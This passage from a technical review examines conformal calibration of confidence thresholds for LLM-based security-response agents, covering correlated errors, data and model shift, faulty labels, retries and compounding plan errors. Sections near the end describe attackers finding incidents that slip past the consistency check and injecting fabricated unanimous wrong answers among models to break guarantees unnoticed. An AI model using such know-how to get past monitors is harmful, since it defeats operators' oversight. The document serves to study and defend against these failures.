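Other studies found much less independence. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), almost all pairs of models chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, and more accurate models had more errors in common. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because an unexpected event makes everyone wrong in the same direction, but human forecasters' errors typically correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3.

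A standard formula converts such correlations into a number of independent votes. If n models have the same error rate and every pair has an error correlation of r, then

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Three models with a correlation of 0.77 count as about 1.2 independent votes. With a correlation of 0.4, nine models count as 2.1 votes, and adding more models can't raise that above 1/r, or 2.5, where r is the correlation. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) discusses this kind of limit for panels of models that judge other models' outputs. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured between 2.0 and 2.5 effective votes for nine models from seven families, and found that the panel was not meaningfully better than its best member.

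Ding's audit also found errors shared by models from different companies. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 GPQA questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of those 14, compared with about five expected by chance. But errors in the answer key would produce the same pattern, since two good models would both choose the correct answer and be marked wrong.

The studies partly conflict because they measure different things. The 9.6% figure counts only questions on which the second model also repeats the error in every sample, and the second model in that study was five times larger than the first. Most of the studies with high correlations used questions with few possible answers, where even unrelated mistakes often match. A second model is therefore most promising for open-ended questions, especially if it is stronger than the first or has access to different documents.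 A team can check whether a second model would help by counting how many of the first model's unanimous wrong answers on the calibration set the second model also gives.

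## What the bound assumes about cases, labels and retries

A threshold calibrated to a 5% limit meets it only if new cases resemble the calibration cases, the calibration labels are right, and each decision gets a single attempt. A plan of many actions needs a further calculation, because limiting the error in each action only weakly limits the error in the whole plan.

### New attacks and a changing mix

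The cases can stop being exchangeable even if no single case looks unusual. Suppose a system has a selective risk of 2% on phishing incidents and 18% on ransomware. If three quarters of its recommendations concern phishing and the rest concern ransomware, its average selective risk is 6%. In a month when half concern ransomware, the average is 10%, although the system is no worse at handling either type.

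In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on multiple-choice questions. When the mix of question groups changed moderately, a single threshold for all questions exceeded its error limit in up to 47% of trials. They also calibrated a separate threshold for each group, such as difficult questions within one subject. On one benchmark, two of their three models stayed within the limit in all 500 trials, but they answered 22 to 37 percentage points fewer questions than with a single threshold. On a harder benchmark, the same two models either abstained on every question or exceeded the limit slightly.

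Separate thresholds also need more labeled cases. Certifying a selective risk of 5% takes 59 error-free accepted cases for one threshold, but five groups with a Bonferroni correction need 90 each, or 450 in total. A new type of attack has no labeled cases, so Salem and colleagues' method falls back on a threshold for a broader group, which would be based entirely on other attacks.

When new cases differ from the calibration cases, the effect depends on how the scores change. In *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, Li (2026) used one dataset to calibrate models that classify network traffic, then ran them on another. The method keeps every label whose probability is above a cutoff, chosen so that the prediction set usually contains the right label. On the new traffic, the sets left out the right label almost every time, in all 12 combinations of model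 and dataset. One model still ranked the right label first for 78% of the traffic, but its cutoff was almost 100% and no label reached it.

This is less serious than it sounds, because 96% to 100% of the sets were empty. A system that abstains when the set is empty would have taken few wrong actions, and operators would have noticed that it had stopped working.

Kotte found the more dangerous outcome, in which the system keeps answering when it should abstain. In 16 tests, Kotte calibrated a threshold on one dataset and used it on another, for example moving from one collection of trivia questions to a harder one. Selective risk exceeded the 10% limit in 14 of them. The models' base error rates on the new data were 40% to 84%, so even with a score that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, the system would have had to withhold 33% to 82% of its answers to meet the limit.

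### Thresholds that adapt

A system can also adjust its threshold as it learns which of its answers were wrong. In adaptive conformal inference, the method Kotte tested, every error raises the threshold and every other case lowers it slightly. With a limit of 10% and a step size of 0.01, an error raises the threshold by 0.009 and any other case lowers it by 0.001. One error therefore cancels out nine other cases, which keeps errors at about one case in ten over the long run. (Kotte's printed formula has the opposite sign, which would loosen the threshold after each error.)

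An adaptive threshold works well when the data change gradually. On data sorted by publication date or source, a fixed threshold missed the target in 15 of 25 settings, while the adaptive threshold missed it in 1. But in the 16 tests with a new dataset, the adaptive threshold also exceeded the limit on selective risk 14 times, at every step size Kotte tried. The few runs that met the limit abstained on 75% to 100% of the cases. Part of the problem is that an abstention lowers the threshold just as a correct answer does, so the method controls the overall error rate instead of selective risk.

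Kotte also proves that no method can guarantee a limit on selective risk under arbitrary changes if it gets feedback only on the cases where it acts. If the system abstains on a new type of attack, it doesn't learn whether its recommendation would have been right. It can find out only by acting, and if that first action is wrong, the selective risk on the new attack is already 100%.

The solution is to get feedback on withheld answers too. A monitor that had this feedback and released answers only while the evidence supported the limit did not exceed the limit in any of the 16 tests. On data where the limit was realistic, the monitor still answered 65% to 97% of cases. A security team could get this feedback by testing both withheld and recommended actions in a digital twin, provided the twin reproduces the new attack correctly.

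### A changed model

Exchangeability also fails when the incidents stay the same but the model changes. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examined changes in temperature and in quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory. When the calibration settings matched those in use, prediction sets for difficult general questions contained the right answer 90% of the time. When the settings differed, this fell to 64% on average and 51% for the worst mismatch. Combining calibration data from several settings gave only 69%. The loss was smaller on commonsense questions, where the average fell from 91% to 83%.

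Hammar and colleagues ran their model with 4-bit quantization, so their threshold of 0.9 may not give a 5% limit for the same model at full precision. Recalibration takes little work for questions with an answer key, because a program can grade the new answers. For security plans, an updated model proposes new actions, so experts have to label a new calibration set by hand after every significant update.

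### An attacker who chooses the case

Attackers can look for cases that defeat the threshold. A 5% pass rate is an average over wrong actions, and it may come from a few kinds of incident in which the sampled answers almost always agree on the same useless step. An attacker who finds one of these can use it every time, so the pass rate for that attacker's incidents could approach 100%.

An attacker may be able to find such an incident without access to the victim's system. Hammar and colleagues published their model's weights, prompts and code, which helps research but would also let an attacker test incidents on a copy. Keeping the model secret would make this harder, although an attacker could still experiment on a similar model.

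Recalibrating after an attack helps only until the attacker changes methods. For actions that could do serious damage, such as shutting down a central server, it is therefore safer to require a test or human approval regardless of the consistency score.

### What the labels miss

A conformal method takes the calibration labels as given. If they are wrong, the actual error rate among all cases is

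actual error rate = labeled error rate + missed errors − false alarms

where missed errors are wrong answers labeled right, and false alarms are right answers labeled wrong, both as shares of all cases.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, measured the difference for models that turn questions into database queries. They sampled 50 candidate queries for each of 508 questions. Their system ran the queries, grouped those that returned the same result, and used the share of candidates in the largest group as the consistency score. They applied conformal risk control with a 10% limit on the overall error rate.

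The usual way to label a query is to run it on the benchmark's database and compare the result with that of a reference query. A wrong query can return the right result by coincidence, as with the count of customers who ordered in March. Liu and colleagues therefore also used a test suite with at least 24 additional databases for each database design, and accepted a query only if its results matched the reference query's on all of them. Two SQL experts also judged the answers of two models without seeing the reference queries or the automatic labels. In 97.9% of cases, the experts agreed on whether the answer was wrong.

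The table shows the overall error rate of the same system under each set of labels, with the threshold calibrated on the single database.

| Who or what judged the answers | XiYan-32B | Kwai-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Single database | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Test suite | 13.0% | 20.3% |
| Two experts | 20.0% | 17.2% |

According to the experts, the error rate was about twice the limit for one model and 1.7 times the limit for the other. The selective risk was higher still, since the system did not answer every question. Liu and colleagues tried nine ways of handling questions that were too vague to judge and disagreements between the experts. Under all nine, the error rate based on the experts' judgments was at least six percentage points above the rate on the single database.

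The stricter test still underestimated the error rate the experts found for XiYan-32B and overestimated it for Kwai-32B. Among answers that passed the test suite, the experts judged 17.7% of XiYan-32B's and 15.1% of Kwai-32B's wrong. Among those that failed, they judged only about 37% wrong for either model.

Many of these disagreements come from faulty reference queries, which Liu and colleagues estimate affect 17.5% of the questions. One question asks for the phone number of a student named Timmothy Ward. The reference query searches for the name in lower case, but the database stores it with capitals, so it finds nothing and a model that returns the right number fails. Another question asks for students who have both a cat and a dog, and the reference query compares only first names. If one Anna has a cat and another has a dog, it returns "Anna", and a model that makes the same mistake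 passes on every database.

The evidence covers one family of benchmark questions and has expert labels for only two models, so other systems may have a larger or smaller gap. The practical lesson is to have experts label at least a sample of the calibration set. They can start with reference queries that return nothing, sort numbers stored as text, or join two tables without saying how the rows match. Calibrating on the test suite also lowered the error rate as judged by experts by 1.4 to 4.6 percentage points, almost entirely because the system answered different, and usually fewer, questions.

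Hammar and colleagues labeled their calibration actions by hand, which avoids faulty reference queries but depends on judging how each action would affect the rest of the recovery. A few mistakes could change the threshold, because only four of their 100 hallucinations can score above it. If they had mistaken five plausible, high-scoring hallucinations for sound actions and left them out, the true pass rate in the complete set would be nine out of 105, or 8.6%, instead of 4%.

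### Grading a score with its own test

The choice of labels also affects which consistency score looks best. Suppose most candidates make the mistake from the March example and count orders instead of customers. If no customer ordered twice, all the queries return the same number. The system gives that answer a perfect score and labels it correct because it matches the reference on that same database. Because the same coincidence produces both the score and the label, the score seems to predict correctness.

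Liu and colleagues tested four consistency scores on four models. They computed each score twice, grouping answers once by their results on the single database and once by their results on the test suite, then graded both versions against labels from each source. In all 16 combinations of score and model, both versions ranked right answers above wrong ones more accurately when the labels came from the same source as the groups. The advantage was about 1 to 10 percentage points. Scores based on token probabilities, which don't depend on query results, showed no such pattern.

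An improvement can still be real. On answers shared by both versions, the test suite's version of the score led by 9.2 points for Kwai-32B and 8.3 for XiYan-32B when judged with the suite's own labels. With expert labels, the lead was 7.0 points for Kwai-32B but only 1.5 for XiYan-32B, too small to distinguish from chance. Designers should therefore compare scores using labels from a source that was not used to form the groups.

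### Several chances to pass

Hammar and colleagues' bound limits the chance that a wrong action passes on one attempt, but their published algorithm keeps sampling new candidates until a set passes. If the chosen action is wrong on each of three independent attempts, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that one of them passes is

1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%

With ten attempts, the upper end of the range after which the researchers suggest interrupting the process, it is 40%.

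Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, give a formula for a system that retries until it accepts an answer. Let a be the chance that an attempt is right and passes, and b the chance that it is wrong and passes. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, then

error rate of the accepted answer = b / (a + b)

With unlimited retries, every case eventually gets an action, so the share of cases that end with a wrong one equals the selective risk of a single attempt. In the earlier example with 1,000 cases, this is 1.6%, compared with 1% without retries. With the weaker score, which let only 40 right actions pass, it is 20%, and the system would need an average of 20 attempts per case, compared with 1.6 for the better score.

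The result is worse if some cases are much harder than others. Suppose the model is always wrong in 200 of the 1,000 cases and always right in the rest. Each wrong attempt has a 5% chance of passing, but with unlimited independent retries, a wrong answer will eventually pass in each of the 200 cases. The final error rate is then 20% even with the better score, the same as without a threshold.

Feedback is supposed to prevent this. If the digital twin shows that an action doesn't work, the model can propose something else, so the attempts are not independent. But feedback also changes the prompt, and the calibration cases appear to come from prompts without feedback. The new candidates may agree more closely because they all respond to the same test result, even if they misinterpret it. A threshold calibrated on first attempts then has no guaranteed pass rate on later ones.

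One remedy is to divide the limit among the attempts. For a total of 5% over three attempts, each gets 1.67%, which requires at least 59 hallucinated calibration cases. Ten attempts would require at least 199. The 5% total holds even if the attempts influence one another, provided each attempt meets its own limit. The team would therefore need separate calibration cases for second and third attempts, with realistic feedback in the prompt.

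It is simpler to run the complete loop on past incidents and grade only the final action. This requires a method such as Learn then Test, because ordinary conformal risk control assumes that raising the threshold never causes an error, and with retries it can. For example, a sound action might pass on the first attempt at a low threshold but fail at a higher one, and a wrong action might then pass on a later attempt.

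### Why 2% does not confirm the 5% bound

Hammar and colleagues measured a hallucination rate of 0.02, which is below the bound of 0.05, but the two numbers have different denominators. The bound applies to the share of wrong actions that pass, whereas the measured rate is presumably a share of all actions.

If 6% of the chosen actions were wrong, as measured without abstention, and 5% of those passed on a single attempt, the overall error rate would be 0.3%. The measured rate with abstention was about seven times as high, which is a third of the rate without it.

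This does not disprove the bound, which covers only first attempts. Retries give wrong actions more chances to pass, and they can replace a sound action with a wrong one after an unnecessary abstention. But retries probably don't fully explain the result if each wrong attempt has a constant 5% chance of passing. It would take about eight wrong attempts in a row to reach a one-third chance that one passes, and the system asked for feedback only 2.24 times on average. Wrong actions may have passed more easily after feedback, or the test incidents may have differed from the calibration cases.

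To test the bound directly, the researchers would have to look only at the first set of candidates at each step, find the sets where the chosen action was a hallucination, and count how many of those passed.

### Twelve actions in a row

Even a low error rate per action adds up over a plan. If each of m actions has a probability p of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is

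1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

The errors in a recovery plan are unlikely to be independent, but the chance of at least one can never exceed m × p. For 12 actions, about the average length of Hammar and colleagues' plans, the results are:

| Error rate per action | At least one error, if independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| 1% | 11.4% | 12% |
| 2% | 21.5% | 24% |
| 5% | 46.0% | 60% |

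To guarantee that at most 5% of plans contain an error, the error rate per action must be no more than about 0.42%. A single wrong action may only waste time, so these figures are not the chance that the recovery fails.

When errors tend to occur together, the chance of at least one error is lower than if they were independent. Li studied this in a pipeline that first classifies network traffic and then identifies the variant of the attack. If each stage fails 5% of the time, at least one fails in 9.75% of cases when the errors are independent, but in only 8.3% at the average correlation that Li measured, 0.30. The correlation was almost zero on one dataset and 0.58 on the other. It barely changed when each stage used a different model, which suggests that it came from cases that are hard for every model. Li shows that for three or more stages, the correlations between pairs are not enough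 to calculate the chance of at least one error.

Dependence between actions can also make a plan more likely to fail. If the system wrongly concludes that it has contained an attack, every later action is based on a false description of the network. The team measured the rate per action on correct descriptions, so that rate no longer applies. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) states more generally that better calibration at each step does not guarantee calibration over the whole sequence.

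Zhao and colleagues measured how errors build up in a current model, GPT-6 Astra, on chains of 16 arithmetic steps with very large numbers. The model made an error on 4.9% of steps. At that rate, 45% of chains should succeed, and 51 of 100 did. When the system checked the result after every four steps and repeated any group that failed, one chain in 100 ended with an error. In total, this used the equivalent of about 25 model calls.

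The arithmetic test checked answers with a program that combined each group of steps into one formula. Incident response has no check that reliable, so a digital twin would have to replace the program. Some actions, such as wiping a server's drive, can't be undone, so the check has to come before the team takes them.

*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) avoids adding up errors by treating each complete sequence of actions as one calibration case. The actions within a sequence can then depend on one another in any way, as long as the sequences are exchangeable. The drawback is that this leaves fewer calibration cases. Hammar and colleagues' 25 incidents would count as 25 cases, and with a 5% limit, conformal risk control would allow no errors in the accepted plans among them. If about one plan in five contains an error, as their measured rate suggests, the threshold would have to block all of those plans.

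### Models that copy one another

Some systems let several models discuss a question before they answer. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, tested how such discussion affects a conformal guarantee. They calibrated four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. They then showed the models a fabricated conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer.

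When the models answered alone, the prediction sets contained the right answer 90% of the time. After the conversation, this fell to 74%. Conversations in which the other models disagreed or all gave the right answer did not cause a drop.

The attack has a larger effect on vulnerable questions than the average shows. Hu and Su combined the four models' probabilities and looked at questions on which the combined system was just confident enough to include the right answer. For these, the share of sets with the right answer fell from 87% to 47%. An attacker can find such questions without knowing the answers. When Hu and Su targeted the 10% of questions on which the system reported the least confidence, the share fell from 92% to 52% on those questions, but only from 90% to 86% overall. A team that monitored only the average could easily miss the attack.

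They also tested a rule under which the system acts if the set contains exactly one answer and otherwise passes the question to a person. When the conversation changed the combined system's top answer from right to wrong, the system acted on the attacker's answer 12% of the time. For a single larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, the figure was 71%.

Standard corrections fail because the questions have not changed. One common method gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones, but the two sets already match, so the weights change nothing. Calibrating each model separately still left three of the four below 90%, at 61%, 72% and 74%.

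Recalibrating on answers given after such conversations restored the 90%. But the system then acted on its own in only 3.6% of cases, compared with 44.6% when it answered without the conversation. Most of this drop comes from the conversation itself, since with the original threshold, the system already acted in only 9.2% of cases under pressure. Recalibrating this way also requires knowing in advance what kind of pressure an attacker will apply.

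These experiments used small models, multiple-choice questions and token probabilities instead of repeated sampling, so they do not show how far a consistency threshold would fail. The same mechanism could still affect a threshold, because a single confident mistake can turn into a unanimous vote if each model sees the others' answers before it votes. Designers can avoid this by collecting every vote before the models see one another's answers and calculating the consistency score from those votes.

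If the models have to share information, the team can at least choose models that resist pressure from other models' answers. In Hu and Su's test, the unanimous wrong answers changed about 76% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers but only 16% of Gemma 2 9B's, although the two were almost equally confident when answering alone. The share of answers that changed also predicted which models' guarantees would fail, and did so much better than accuracy or confidence.
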